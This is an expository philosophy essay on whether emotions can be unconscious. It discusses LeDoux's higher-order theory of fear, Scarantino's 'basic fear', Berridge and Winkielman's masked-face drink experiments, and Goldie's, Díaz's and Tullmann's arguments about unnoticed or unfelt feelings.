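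The theory makes self-awareness essential to emotion. As LeDoux and Brown write, "no self, no emotion". On this view, an animal that was aware of danger but could not represent itself as the one in danger would not be afraid. By 2026, however, LeDoux was telling Horgan that he now saw the self as "an unnecessary construct". He and Brown had described the self as a set of memories about who one is and how one acts and feels, so they could probably restate the requirement in terms of such memories. But a creature without those memories would still not count as having emotions, even if it seemed distressed.

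LeDoux and Brown define fear at the start of their article as the conscious feeling a person has when in danger. Unconscious fear is impossible on that definition, whichever theory of consciousness is true. They present the claim that "emotions can never be unconscious" as an implication of their view, but the higher-order theory explains only what it takes to feel afraid, not why an unfelt state cannot be fear.

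They also infer that people can never be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling, because the emotion is the experience. On this view, the woman who feels uneasy about a deadline and blames coffee may be uneasy without being afraid. Yet their theory distinguishes passively noticing a state, which is enough for experience, from deliberately examining the experience, which takes a further representation. That representation could be wrong, so the theory leaves room for mistakes about emotion. A man could feel angry while washing the dishes, examine his experience and sincerely but mistakenly conclude that he was not angry.

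### How much depends on the higher-order theory

Majeed argues that someone can accept the main lesson of LeDoux's work without accepting the higher-order theory. The lesson is that findings about the amygdala's response to threats are not findings about the experience of fear. It requires only that the experience does not consist of activity in subcortical circuits such as those centred on the amygdala. People who accept this can disagree about where in the brain the experience arises.

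Damasio's theory attributes feelings to brain areas that sense the state of the body. If he is right, the amygdala may trigger the bodily changes that a frightened person feels, but its activity is still not the feeling. Panksepp's theory challenges that conclusion more seriously, because it holds that people and other mammals share subcortical circuits that themselves produce feelings of fear.

Panksepp's theory also affects how researchers should interpret the experiments with unseen threats. He thought that the feelings these circuits produce can occur without reflective awareness, so a person might feel afraid and be unable to report it. LeDoux and Brown object that such experiences are difficult to verify or falsify. That difficulty is a good reason not to rely on them in an experiment, but it does not show that they never occur. So Majeed is right that the negative claim does not require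 the higher-order theory, but part of the evidence for that claim depends on people usually being able to report what they feel.

The patients with amygdala damage are better evidence in this respect because they report a feeling, so researchers do not have to infer anything from the absence of a report. Their reports are hard to reconcile with the view that all fear is activity in the amygdala, but another subcortical area might produce the feeling.

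### The surplus meaning of "fear"

LeDoux's case for changing the vocabulary depends on "surplus meaning", a phrase he takes from older debates about psychological theory. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced "intervening variables" to connect what an experimenter does to an animal with what the animal does next. In this sense, "fear" labeled the connection between a threat and a defensive response and implied nothing about experience. Later psychologists used the word for a physiological state, and neuroscientists then used it for activity in the amygdala.

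The word "fear" kept its everyday meaning throughout. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer wrote explicitly that consciously experienced fear causes a rat's behaviour. Others wrote of frightened rats without explaining what they meant. When LeDoux contacted several researchers from this tradition, the four who responded all said they had not meant a conscious feeling, though a reader of their articles could easily have thought they had.

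LeDoux argues that scientists should stop using the word "fear" for the amygdala's threat circuit. People normally take "fear" to mean the experience of being afraid, so if scientists call this a fear circuit, readers will assume that it produces that experience, although the scientists have measured only behaviour and physiology. In his view, the assumption is false because the evidence indicates that a different circuit produces the experience. In *Semantics, Surplus Meaning, and the Science of Fear*, he uses himself as an example. He had consistently said that the amygdala works non-consciously, yet both scientists and journalists credited him with showing how it produces feelings of fear.

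Majeed finds the same mistake in philosophy. In 2002 Luc Faucher and Christine Tappolet reviewed evidence that the amygdala affects attention. They described the amygdala as the hub of fear and concluded that fear directs attention. Majeed has no objection if "fear" here means the response to a threat. But Faucher and Tappolet took their conclusion to support Ronald de Sousa's hypothesis that emotions help people reason by directing their attention. Majeed thinks that de Sousa was writing about felt emotions, and evidence about the amygdala alone does not show that feelings direct attention. His criticism depends partly on this reading, though he admits that de Sousa does not explicitly say that emotions are conscious.

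LeDoux thinks the confusion has harmed medical research. Drug developers have looked for anxiety treatments by testing whether drugs make animals freeze less or avoid threats less. According to LeDoux, the resulting drugs act on the wrong circuit, so they are more likely to change people's behaviour than to relieve their feelings of fear. In a statement for The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), he wrote that "emotion and consciousness need each other". He argued that people go to therapists because they feel bad, and that the failure to find effective new drugs shows that "you cannot treat human mental problems with drugs that change animal behavior".

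The statement is stronger than his own theory allows. He holds that survival circuits contribute indirectly to felt fear, so a drug that calmed them might also make a person feel less afraid. In 2017 he claimed only that changing behaviour and physiology is not normally enough for lasting relief from fear. The failures are consistent with LeDoux's diagnosis but are weak evidence for it, because they could have other causes, such as differences between rats and people, or between a rat's response to a shock and an anxiety disorder.

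Some of his colleagues think his remedy would do harm. Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington argued that an emphasis on subjective experience would return psychiatry to the "dark ages". Fanselow was one of the researchers who had told LeDoux that they did not mean a feeling by "fear". Someone can also share LeDoux's view of treatment without accepting his vocabulary, since a clinic can measure how patients feel no matter what it calls the circuit in the amygdala.

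### Keeping "fear" for the motive state

Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, agrees with LeDoux that different circuits produce defensive behaviour and felt fear. But he wants to keep emotion words for the states that motivate behaviour, whether or not people feel them. He uses "basic fear" for the state that the subcortical threat circuit produces, and "feeling of fear" for the experience.

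| | LeDoux in 1996 | LeDoux now | Scarantino |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state that drives defensive behaviour | Implicit fear | Defensive motive state | Basic fear |
| The experience of being afraid | Explicit fear | Fear | Feeling of fear |

Scarantino is also sympathetic to higher-order theories of consciousness. He proposes that basic fear becomes conscious when the cortex represents the person as being in that state. Otherwise, the fear stays unconscious but still motivates behaviour. He and LeDoux can therefore give nearly the same account of how fear comes to be felt and still disagree about whether unfelt fear is possible.

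He uses "basic fear" for only some of what people call fear. He thinks everyday emotion words cover cases too varied for science, so researchers should define narrower categories that allow useful generalisations. In his theory, a basic emotion gives priority to certain kinds of action, such as avoiding a danger, while learning and circumstances determine the details. This differs from older theories in which a basic emotion sets off a fixed sequence of expressions and actions.

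Scarantino makes three replies to the argument from surplus meaning. The first is that everyday speech treats emotions as causes of behavior, not only as feelings. People say, for example, that Maria slapped Lucas because she was angry. This weakens the claim that emotion words simply name experiences, but it does not show that people think anger can be unfelt, since they may think the feeling caused the slap. LeDoux believes that people do think feelings of fear cause their responses to threats, and that they are wrong. In his view, the threat sets off the feeling and the response at about the same time, and people mistake the feeling for the cause of the response.

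Scarantino also argues that scientists should not define their terms by common sense. Like Ortony, he cites Pluto. The public was probably confused when astronomers stopped calling it a planet, but that was no reason to change the definition back. This only partly answers LeDoux, who accepts that scientific terms may differ from everyday ones but objects that, in this case, scientists themselves keep slipping back into the everyday meaning.

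Scarantino's last reply addresses that complaint. He points out that many emotion researchers, including Damasio, Scherer and the psychologist Paul Ekman, now distinguish emotions from feelings. If they read that fear depends on the cortex, they may wrongly conclude that LeDoux has found the system for avoiding danger there. LeDoux's vocabulary could then cause the same kind of confusion it is supposed to prevent. Which usage misleads more people is an empirical question, and both men answer it with examples. LeDoux has some relevant experience, because he used "implicit fear" for years and readers still misunderstood him. "Basic fear" might be no clearer, since it also contains the word "fear".

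### The comparison with memory

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, who wrote the article in The Transmitter, notes that researchers who reserve "emotion" for conscious experience apply a stricter standard to it than to other mental functions. Researchers say that a monkey or a baby has "recognition memory" if it looks longer at a new picture than at one it has seen before, without first asking whether it consciously experiences remembering. Rust reports concerns that the stricter standard for emotion discourages research on animals and makes the work hard to explain to the public. For example, fewer people would want to read about a "temporally extended affective state" than about a mood.

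LeDoux once made a similar comparison in *The Emotional Brain*, arguing that the subjective side of memory and vision had not held back research on them and should not hold back research on emotion. He also took the terms "implicit" and "explicit" from memory research, but by 2017 he had decided that they worked less well for emotion because the everyday meaning of "fear" was too strong. But his criticism also covers memory, which he lists with pain, perception and motivation as areas in which researchers use the same words for experiences and for circuits that control behaviour.

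Scarantino draws the opposite lesson from memory research. When researchers found that the everyday word "memory" covered several systems, they kept it and added qualifiers such as "short-term" and "long-term". He sees no reason why researchers could not do the same with "fear".

Rust notes that researchers can often check a memory against what happened, but have no comparable way to check how afraid someone feels. This makes feelings harder to study than memories, but it does not count against using "fear" for a motive state that researchers identify by its causes and effects. LeDoux's objection to that usage depends on his claim that people associate "fear" with experience more closely than they do "memory". People readily say that someone remembers how to ride a bicycle when she is not thinking about bicycles. Díaz's surveys do not show whether people use "fear" as flexibly.

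## Berridge and Winkielman on unconscious liking

LeDoux stopped using "fear" for reactions that nobody feels, but Berridge and Winkielman defend a similar use of "liking". In *What is an unconscious emotion* (2003), they argue that a stimulus a person does not consciously see can cause a positive or negative reaction that she is also unaware of. The controversial claim is that she can be unaware of the reaction. Öhman and Soares's participants did not consciously see the snakes, but they said they felt worse. Berridge and Winkielman think that a reaction can sometimes change what a person does without changing how she feels.

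Berridge and Winkielman put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction itself and not the conscious pleasure that ordinarily accompanies it. When someone tastes something sweet, brain systems below the cortex produce the "liking", and separate systems for awareness interact with them so that she feels pleasure. If the two sets of systems become decoupled, she can have the "liking" without the pleasure. They call this "a genuinely unconscious emotion".

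### Reactions to taste without a cortex

Some infants are born with a brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, but no cortex and almost nothing else above it. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, describe Steiner's 1973 report that these infants still suck their lips and smile at sugar, but gape and wrinkle their noses at something bitter. Apes, monkeys and even rats make some of the same movements.

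Researchers can also strengthen or reverse these reactions in rats. If they inject a certain drug into the part of the brainstem that receives taste signals, a rat licks its lips more when it tastes sugar. If they destroy the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, the rat gapes and shakes its head at food it would normally accept eagerly.

One objection is that such movements are only reflexes. Winkielman and colleagues agree that a reflex is not affect, and that a single-celled organism has no affect when it moves towards food. In their view, an animal has affect only if it assesses something as good or bad and the assessment causes a temporary, coordinated change in several systems, such as the heart, hormones and muscles. They think reptiles meet these conditions. An infant's smile at sugar does not meet them by itself. The rats' movements look less like a fixed reflex, because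 a hungry rat makes more of them than a full one in response to the same sugar, much as people enjoy food more when hungry.

Winkielman and his co-authors also argue from evolution. Animals needed to approach food and avoid predators, and it would have been inefficient if only a brain capable of consciousness could make them do so. Fish, reptiles, birds and mammals have similar circuits for these reactions, although they differ greatly in the brain structures that consciousness seems to require.

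Both arguments assume that the circuits below the cortex do not produce feelings on their own. Panksepp thought they did, and if he was right, an infant without a cortex might enjoy the sugar but be unable to say so. The evolutionary argument is also limited because "liking" could have existed without pleasure in early animals and still always come with pleasure in people. To show that people can have "liking" without pleasure, Berridge and Winkielman needed participants who could say how they felt.

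### The drink experiments

In 1997 Winkielman, Robert Zajonc and Norbert Schwarz found that unseen happy and angry faces changed how much people liked Chinese characters. The participants later remembered no change in mood, but they could have felt one and forgotten it. So in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005), Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger asked some participants about their feelings immediately after showing them the faces.

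Thirty-nine students took part in the first experiment. They rated their thirst and hunger, then judged whether faces with neutral expressions on a screen were male or female. Just before each of these faces, the screen showed another face for 16 milliseconds. The neutral face replaced it immediately, which kept the students from consciously seeing it. In the first eight trials, the hidden faces were also neutral, to provide a baseline. In the next eight, each student was shown only happy, only neutral or only angry hidden faces.

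After each set of trials, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt "right now, at this very moment". They also poured themselves a lemon-lime drink from an opaque pitcher and drank as much as they wanted, while the researchers secretly recorded the amounts. Some students rated their feelings first and others drank first. In a later test, the students tried to pick out the hidden face from a pair. They were right 51.6 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

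The hidden expressions had no significant overall effect on how much the students poured or drank. Their effect depended on thirst, as the table shows. "Thirsty" and "not thirsty" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average thirst rating.

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poured, thirsty | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Poured, average thirst | 47 ml | 55 ml | 62 ml |
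| Drunk, thirsty | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Drunk, average thirst | 23 ml | 27 ml | 32 ml |
| Drunk, not thirsty | 34 ml | 26 ml | 17 ml |
| Mood, thirsty (−5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal, thirsty (−5 to 5) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Only the differences in how much thirsty students poured and drank were statistically significant. They poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones, and drank nearly four times as much. They rated their mood slightly lower after happy faces, but this difference was not significant. Across all the students, mood was unrelated to how much they poured or drank.

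The amounts in the table are estimates from a statistical model, not averages for separate groups of thirsty and less thirsty students. Because the model uses data from 39 people divided among three kinds of face, the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also did not appear when the researchers ran another round with the opposite expressions. They suggest that the students' reactions to faces had worn off, or that the first round made it hard to produce the opposite reaction.

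In the second experiment, 29 students saw hidden happy or angry faces after a neutral baseline, took one sip of the drink and rated it. They also rated their mood on 20 words such as "excited", "scared" and "irritable". Students who rated the drink straight after the faces said they would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Among thirsty students, the estimates were 38 cents and 10 cents. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup of the drink after happy faces, compared with one or two sips after angry ones. The expressions had no significant effect on mood, even among thirsty students.

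The difference in price is weaker evidence for an unfelt reaction than it may seem. Students who rated their mood first would pay about the same after either expression, 33 or 34 cents. The price differed only among students who reported their mood after tasting and rating the drink, when a brief feeling could have faded. The first experiment is better in this respect, since Winkielman and Berridge report that the faces affected consumption even among students who rated their feelings immediately after seeing them.

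### Whether the students liked the drink more

Winkielman and colleagues explain the results in terms of the drink's incentive value, meaning how strongly it attracts someone. Thirst makes a drink more attractive, and they propose that the unseen faces briefly increased or reduced this attraction. The drink had little attraction for students who were not thirsty, so the faces made little difference.

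This explanation fits the finding that the faces changed how much thirsty students wanted the drink but not how delicious or sweet they found it. Whiting says that happy faces made participants rate the drink as more pleasant, but neither experiment found this. Berridge distinguishes "liking" a reward from "wanting" it, and links the neurotransmitter dopamine with "wanting". Pouring more of a drink and offering to pay more for it seem to show "wanting". Berridge could reply that a rating of deliciousness measures conscious pleasure, while "liking" is an underlying reaction. But then nothing the researchers measured in the students distinguishes "liking" from "wanting". The smiles and gapes of infants and rats are better evidence of "liking", though neither can report what they feel.

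### Whether the faces caused affect at all

The faces may have only brought ideas to mind, such as "good" for a smile and "bad" for an angry face, and these ideas could have influenced how the students judged an unfamiliar drink. Psychologists call this semantic priming, and it would not require any affective reaction.

Winkielman and colleagues make three replies. First, the idea of "bad" should affect whatever a student judges next, but the faces did not affect mood ratings even when the students gave those first. Second, the idea should have affected ratings of taste as well as price. Third, semantic priming does not easily explain why thirst strengthened the effect and hunger did not. This last reply is the weakest, because thirsty students had more reason than hungry ones to think about a drink, so an idea of "good" or "bad" might have influenced them more.

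Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, tested the explanation by comparing pictures with words. If ideas alone were responsible, a picture of a gun and the word "gun" should have similar effects. In their first experiment, 50 students saw happy and angry faces, and words that were as positive or negative as the faces, for either 10 milliseconds or a clearly visible 200 milliseconds. They drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and the effect was again stronger in thirsty students. Words did not have this effect, and thirsty students even drank less after positive words than after negative ones.

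In the second experiment, 48 students saw either pictures of objects and scenes or words for the same things. Those who saw pictures drank more after positive ones than after negative ones, while those who saw words tended to do the opposite. Thirst made no difference this time. All the pictures and words were visible, so this experiment provides no evidence about reactions to unseen pictures.

Díaz takes these results as evidence against semantic priming. They do count against its simplest form, but pictures may convey their meaning more readily than words. Winkielman and Gogolushko reject this possibility, partly because it predicts changes in ratings of mood and of the drink, which they did not find. They admit that the rejection is tentative. Neither explanation accounts for the reversed effect of words, since both predict only that words have a weaker effect than pictures.

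Whiting suggests instead that the unseen faces changed the students' behaviour directly, without causing an emotion or an evaluation. But a face shown for a fraction of a second can affect how much someone pours later only if it leaves some change in that person. In the drink experiments, this change influenced several responses and depended on thirst, so it was not simply a tendency to make a particular movement. In later work with the same method, unseen happy faces also made people more willing to risk a dollar on an even chance of winning $2.50.

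Whiting could accept that the faces changed the students and still deny that the change was affective. Physical measurements offer some evidence against him. In their 2011 chapter, Winkielman and colleagues report that unseen happy and angry faces slightly activated the muscles for smiling and frowning, and changed people's startle responses in the direction their theory predicts. Imitation may explain the muscle activity, but it does not so easily explain the change in startle. These findings make an affective reaction a reasonable explanation of the drinking, though the researchers did not take these measurements from the 39 students.

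### Whether the students felt something anyway

The students may have had feelings too weak or brief to report. Winkielman and his co-authors answer that a reaction strong enough to change how much people drank was probably strong enough for them to notice. Whiting replies that even a slight feeling could have a large effect on behaviour. He has a good point here, because the students had little reason to pour any particular amount, so a small influence could make a large difference. The gap between 37 and 79 millilitres is also less than three tablespoons.

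The mood ratings cannot exclude such a feeling either. Researchers may miss a modest change in mood in a small sample, and Winkielman and his co-authors acknowledge that negative results are never conclusive. Winkielman and Gogolushko, who again found no significant change in mood, call for much larger samples and for statistics that can measure evidence for the absence of an effect. They describe any conclusion about unconscious emotion from these experiments as "tentative". Still, the ratings do not support the idea of weak feelings, because thirsty students in the first experiment reported slightly better moods after angry faces than after happy ones.

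The students may also have had ordinary feelings but not noticed them. Whiting points out that young children have emotions even though they surely cannot reflect on them. Díaz replies that the researchers explicitly asked the students how they felt, and that nothing else occupied their attention while they answered. The people in Block's example may not notice the drill while they talk, but they would probably notice it if someone asked what they could hear.

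Díaz's reply is strong against the possibility that the students still had a feeling when they answered, but weaker against the possibility that they had one only briefly, while judging faces. A brief feeling could have ended before the question and still left them more or less inclined to drink. Winkielman and his co-authors themselves suggest that the absorbing task may have "obliterated" any conscious effect on mood. They claim only that people's reactions to unseen stimuli can change behaviour without being felt, not that people never feel them.

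Díaz adds a case from addiction research. According to him, Fischman and Foltin reported in 1992 that participants said they were choosing at random between a low dose of cocaine and a placebo, but consistently chose the cocaine. Díaz takes this to suggest that unconscious emotions were influencing them. But someone who says she is choosing at random is only denying that she has a preference. She might have felt slightly better after the cocaine without connecting that feeling with her choice, or she might have come to want it without enjoying it. The case is better evidence that people can be wrong about why they choose something than that they have unfelt emotions.

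### From unfelt affect to unfelt emotion

If the students did have positive and negative reactions but felt nothing, this would show that affect can be unconscious. But as Ortony objects, it would not show that any specific emotion can be unconscious.

The researchers designed the experiments only to compare positive reactions with negative ones. They chose angry faces partly because people detect something negative in a briefly shown angry face more easily than in a fearful, disgusted or sad one. They also avoided disgusted faces because disgust might have its own effect on drinking. An angry face need not make a student angry, since it could frighten her or merely signal disapproval. Any of these reactions might make a thirsty student drink less, so researchers cannot tell from the amount she drinks which one she had.

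In 2011 Winkielman, Berridge and Sher claimed "decent evidence" for unconscious affect but knew of no study showing that a specific emotion can be unconscious. They expected that a study could show this, at least for basic emotions. Even reptiles seem to respond differently to situations that call for fear, rage or rejection, so such differences may not require elaborate thought. They granted that guilt may be different, because feeling guilty seems to involve believing that one has done wrong. For disgust and sadness, they thought the main difficulty was practical, since it is hard to keep people from consciously seeing a complex picture strong enough to cause the emotion.

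The drink experiments leave Clore's view of emotion intact, because he already accepts unconscious affect. They more seriously challenge the view that affect is an experience of pleasure or displeasure, which Winkielman and Berridge attribute to the psychologist Nico Frijda. If the students' reactions were positive or negative but unfelt, affect does not require such an experience. But an unfelt negative reaction would not alone mean that the man at the sink is angry. It might explain why he wants to get away from the dishes, but he could want that out of disgust or sadness. Showing that he is angry without feeling it would require evidence of a reaction specific to anger, such as an urge to retaliate against his wife for leaving him the washing-up.

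## Feelings that go unnoticed and feelings that go unfelt

Defenders of the feeling requirement usually say that people who seem to have an unconscious emotion do feel it but do not reflect on it. Díaz finds this answer in the work of the philosopher Peter Goldie, the psychologists John Lambie and Anthony Marcel, Deonna and Teroni, and Whiting. A few philosophers instead propose that a feeling can itself be unconscious. If they are right, an emotion could consist entirely of a feeling and still be unconscious.

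Much of the discussion concerns Goldie's example of a driver, which Cochrane quotes in *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*. The driver sees an out-of-control car coming towards him on the wrong side of the road. He understands the danger and quickly gets out of the way. After stopping, he thinks with horror of how close he came to dying. He finds that he is sweating, his heart is pounding and his knuckles are white from gripping the wheel. Looking back, he agrees that he was afraid while he was swerving, but says he did not feel fear at the time.

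Goldie thinks the driver was emotionally engaged with the world but was not reflecting on his own state, even though the driver's last remark, taken literally, describes an unfelt emotion. Elsewhere, in *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, Goldie distinguishes two kinds of feeling that help to explain how this is possible. Bodily feelings are about the condition of one's body, whereas what he calls "feelings towards" are about the object of the emotion. The driver may have had a vivid feeling towards the oncoming car while paying no attention to his pounding heart.

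Cochrane agrees that the driver had an emotional experience of the road. He points out that people often describe frightening events without mentioning their bodies. They say that everything slowed down, that sounds became harsher, or that they could see nothing but the attacker's weapon.

A follower of James could add that the driver also felt his body faintly, since James thought that some awareness of the body, "however inattentive", accompanies everything else a person knows. Cochrane answers by supposing that the driver has a condition like blindsight, so that his brain monitors his heart and muscles but he cannot consciously feel them. Cochrane thinks the driver would still be in an emotional state, because his body would still respond urgently to the danger and protect him from it. If so, James was wrong to identify emotions with bodily feelings. But the example does not refute the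 feeling requirement, because this driver still experiences the oncoming car as dangerous. To refute it, Cochrane would have to remove that experience too, and it is much less obvious that a driver without it would be afraid.

The driver also might not have been afraid until his car stopped. A skilled driver might swerve without fear, and the horror in Goldie's story comes afterwards. When the driver agrees that he had been afraid, he may be inferring this from his sweat and his pounding heart. Goldie's example therefore shows how someone could feel fear without noticing it, but it cannot show that this happens to real drivers.

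### How attention affects what people notice

Block's example of the pneumatic drill is a useful model for the driver's case. If the two people talking by the window heard the drill before noon, their conversation explains why they did not notice it. Similarly, the effort of avoiding a crash could explain why the driver did not notice his fear.

This explanation assumes that people can experience things they are not attending to. Prinz denies that unattended states are felt, and Díaz cites experimental evidence against the idea that people experience more than they can access. The drill example does not settle the matter, because everyone agrees that the noise reached the two people's ears. The question is whether they experienced it. Similarly, the driver's sweat shows that his body was reacting but not that he felt anything.

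If Whiting is right about young children, a person can feel an emotion without reflecting on it. That would be enough to show that the driver is not a clear counterexample, but it would not be evidence that the driver felt afraid.

Lambie and Marcel, in *Consciousness and the varieties of emotion experience*, describe in more detail how attention shapes an emotional experience. They distinguish the experience itself, which they call first-order phenomenology, from second-order awareness of it. They propose that what an emotional experience is like depends on three aspects of attention:

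- Its mode. A person may take in the experience as a whole or analyse it into parts, and may be immersed in it or detached from it.
- Its direction, which may be towards oneself or towards the world.
- Its focus, which may be on evaluating the situation or on acting.

While the driver is swerving, he is absorbed in the road and in what to do. Once the car has stopped, he can examine his own state with more detachment. His fear may therefore have begun as an experience of a terrifying road and only later become an experience of himself as frightened. If so, he is right that he noticed no fear in himself while he was swerving, but it does not follow that he felt nothing.

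Nico Frijda uses these distinctions in *Emotion experience* (2005) to explain why researchers describe emotional feelings so differently. He argues that the feelings themselves differ, because people attend in different ways during an emotion. A question such as "Did you feel afraid?" is therefore a less reliable test than it seems. Someone whose attention was entirely on the road might answer no because she is trying to remember a feeling inside herself.

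In *The nature and meaning of emotional consciousness*, the philosopher Sarah Arnaud makes a related distinction between consciousness *through* an emotion and consciousness *of* it. When someone is afraid, the unpleasantness and arousal she feels make her conscious of the world as frightening, which is consciousness through fear. She can also become conscious of the fear itself, in two ways. In what Arnaud calls phenomenal access, the unpleasantness and arousal themselves become conscious, whether or not she has any concept of them. In cognitive access, she applies concepts to her situation, for example by understanding the thing she fears as a threat or connecting her urge to run with danger.

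Arnaud believes this distinction makes the two sides of the dispute compatible. Clore would be right that every emotion involves consciousness through the emotion, and his opponents would be right that people sometimes lack consciousness of it. But many of his opponents, including Díaz, Berridge and Winkielman, think an emotion can occur without any experience at all, and so without consciousness through the emotion. Arnaud notes that most emotion researchers accept that emotions have a phenomenology, but they could still think that some emotions lack it.

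If the unpleasantness of fear becomes conscious only when a person gains phenomenal access to it, as in Arnaud's account, it is also hard to see how she was feeling it before. Arnaud could answer that she was feeling it without being aware of it as a state of her own, as Lambie and Marcel would say. Otherwise, she seems to have had an unpleasant feeling that was not yet conscious, which is what defenders of unfelt feelings believe can happen.

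### People who look for a feeling and find none

Díaz accepts that distraction explains the driver's case well. It may also explain Deonna and Teroni's example of someone who realises he is angry only when another person tells him he has been behaving atrociously for several minutes. But Díaz objects that distraction cannot explain every case. He assumes that people can at least in principle access anything they experience, so when someone cannot notice a feeling, something must be preventing them. In Block's example it is the conversation, but Díaz argues that in other cases nothing prevents the person from noticing.

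His main example is the friend who attacks arguments too forcefully after a hurtful remark. The friend searches himself for a bad feeling, with nothing distracting him, and finds none. If he was angry, he seems to have been angry without feeling it.

There are two good replies. First, stopping to look for a feeling may change what one feels. The friend might have felt a flash of irritation each time he pounced on an argument, but nothing once he sat quietly and examined himself. Lambie and Marcel's account makes this plausible, since the friend has gone from being immersed in the argument to being detached from it. Second, one can attend to a feeling and still not recognise it. Schwitzgebel thinks he failed to recognise his anger over the dishes even while he was sincerely looking for it.

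The example is also imaginary, and Díaz acknowledges that some readers will find it implausible, so he turns to evidence from real people. He relies most on the drink experiment, in which unseen faces affected how much people drank but not how they said they felt. He then describes several cases that he considers weaker because the researchers were not testing for unconscious emotion.

The best-studied of these concerns people psychologists call repressors, who report less anxiety than highly anxious people but have similar bodily responses. In 2005 Nazanin Derakshan and Michael Eysenck found that repressors, when asked to focus on their feelings, reported as much anxiety and as many negative thoughts as other people. As Díaz acknowledges, this suggests that repressors feel anxious but usually do not attend to it. On its own, the finding supports Goldie's side.

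Díaz takes another result to suggest, however, that repressors may really not have felt anxious. They did better than other people on tasks that anxiety might affect, such as solving anagrams with negative content. But people who habitually keep their attention away from their anxiety might also do better on such tasks, because the anxiety would distract them less. The reports are also ambiguous, since asking people to focus on their feelings could make them anxious. The research on repressors shows that people can have bodily signs of anxiety without reporting it, but not whether they feel anxiety without noticing it or don't feel it at all.

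A novice parachutist is a more striking case. According to Díaz, Fenz and Epstein reported in 1967 that this man was amazed by his own calm as he waited to make his first jump. Then he glanced down and noticed that his knees were knocking. Unlike Goldie's driver, he must have already thought about how he felt, since he was amazed at his calm. This makes it harder to say that he was too distracted to notice his fear. A first parachute jump is also an obvious thing to be afraid of, so fear is a more likely explanation for his knocking knees than it would be in most settings.

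Even so, the case is a brief anecdote. He may have called himself calm because he felt only mildly afraid compared with the panic he had expected. The anecdote also omits what he felt after he looked down. If he then noticed that he was frightened, he may have been frightened all along, or the sight of his knees may have frightened him. If he still felt calm, that would be stronger evidence of unfelt fear.

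In 1945 Grinker and Spiegel described an air force bombardier who, after an incident on one of his flights, fainted whenever his plane reached a certain altitude. He first trembled, turned pale and breathed rapidly, but in several psychiatric interviews he denied being afraid. The regular pattern is evidence that something about the flights distressed him. But an airman might be reluctant to admit fear, even to himself. And unless the psychiatrists questioned him in the air, he was reporting from memory what he had felt shortly before losing consciousness. The parachutist's case is stronger in this respect, because he formed his impression of calm while waiting to jump.

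In all these cases, a defender of the feeling requirement can say that the feeling was too weak, too brief or too hard to recognise. Díaz replies that researchers can distinguish weak feelings from absent ones only if they assume that people can access their own experiences and tell whether those experiences are pleasant or unpleasant, at least when they have no motive to get it wrong. This is fair, because someone who rejects every sincere denial of feeling makes the requirement impossible to test. But the assumption is safest when people report a strong feeling as it occurs, and most of Díaz's cases involve feelings that would have been slight or would already have passed.

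The man at the sink may have been too absorbed in the washing-up and his grievances to notice any anger before his wife spoke, but distraction does not explain why he finds none when he stops and looks. Someone who thinks he felt angry even then must also claim, as Schwitzgebel did about himself, that the man is bad at recognising what he feels.

### The case for unfelt feelings

The philosopher Michael Lacewing sorts accounts of unconscious emotion into three families. In the first, a person with an unconscious emotion has conscious feelings, as Goldie and Whiting would say of the driver. In the second, which includes Díaz's view, an unconscious emotion involves no feelings at all. In the third, it involves feelings that are themselves unconscious. Lacewing did not think anyone had yet worked out a fully satisfactory account.

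Tullmann (2020), in *The Case for Unfelt Feelings*, keeps the idea that emotions consist at least partly of feelings but denies that feelings must be conscious. Her main example is the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, who has loved Mr Knightley for years without knowing it. When Emma learns that her friend Harriet hopes to marry him, she asks herself why this is so much worse than if Harriet were in love with another man, Frank Churchill. She suddenly realises that Mr Knightley must marry nobody but herself.

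Following Lacewing, Tullmann describes three ways to understand someone like Emma. She may have had only unconscious beliefs and judgements, and no emotion. She may have had conscious bodily sensations but not been conscious of the judgements that went with them. Or she may have had an emotion whose feeling was unconscious. Tullmann prefers the last explanation.

Emma's discovery does not clearly support it. Much of her love seems to be a standing emotion, like Joan's love for her partner, and people disagree about whether standing emotions are emotions at all. In the scene, Emma is plainly distressed at the thought of Harriet marrying Mr Knightley, and she works out that she loves him by asking why the thought distresses her so much. She seems to discover what a conscious feeling means, much as Walter did when he realised he was angry with his wife.

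Tullmann's other example from the novel comes closer to an unfelt feeling. At a ball, Mr Elton humiliates Harriet by refusing to dance with her, and Mr Knightley rescues her by dancing with her. Emma is delighted. Tullmann then imagines Emma dancing with Mr Knightley later, smiling to herself, laughing more readily than usual and moving a little more lightly. She is so absorbed in the dance and the conversation that her joy may not be apparent to her. Afterwards she could work out from her behaviour that she had been happy.

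But Goldie and Whiting would expect Emma to feel joy without noticing it here, since her attention is as occupied as that of the people in Block's example. Tullmann needs a case in which Emma's joy had its usual quality but Emma did not experience it. That she smiled and laughed while distracted doesn't show whether she failed to experience her joy or only failed to notice it.

Tullmann also cites experiments on unconscious perception, such as one from 1951 in which Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary flashed patterns of letters too quickly for people to identify them. Patterns that had earlier been paired with an electric shock produced stronger bodily responses. Tullmann argues that feelings at least accompany bodily responses, so these responses are some evidence, though not proof, that a feeling is present. The inference is weak because people know that feelings accompany bodily responses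 only from cases in which they consciously feel something. The dispute is over whether a feeling is also present when they report none.

Tullmann's more interesting argument concerns the effects of feelings. Most people think that fear makes them run partly because of how it feels. If the quality of a feeling never affected behaviour, feelings would be epiphenomenal, meaning that they would have causes but no effects. She suggests that when an unconscious emotion has the same effects as a conscious one, the same quality may be producing them. If so, a feeling's quality can affect behaviour without being conscious.

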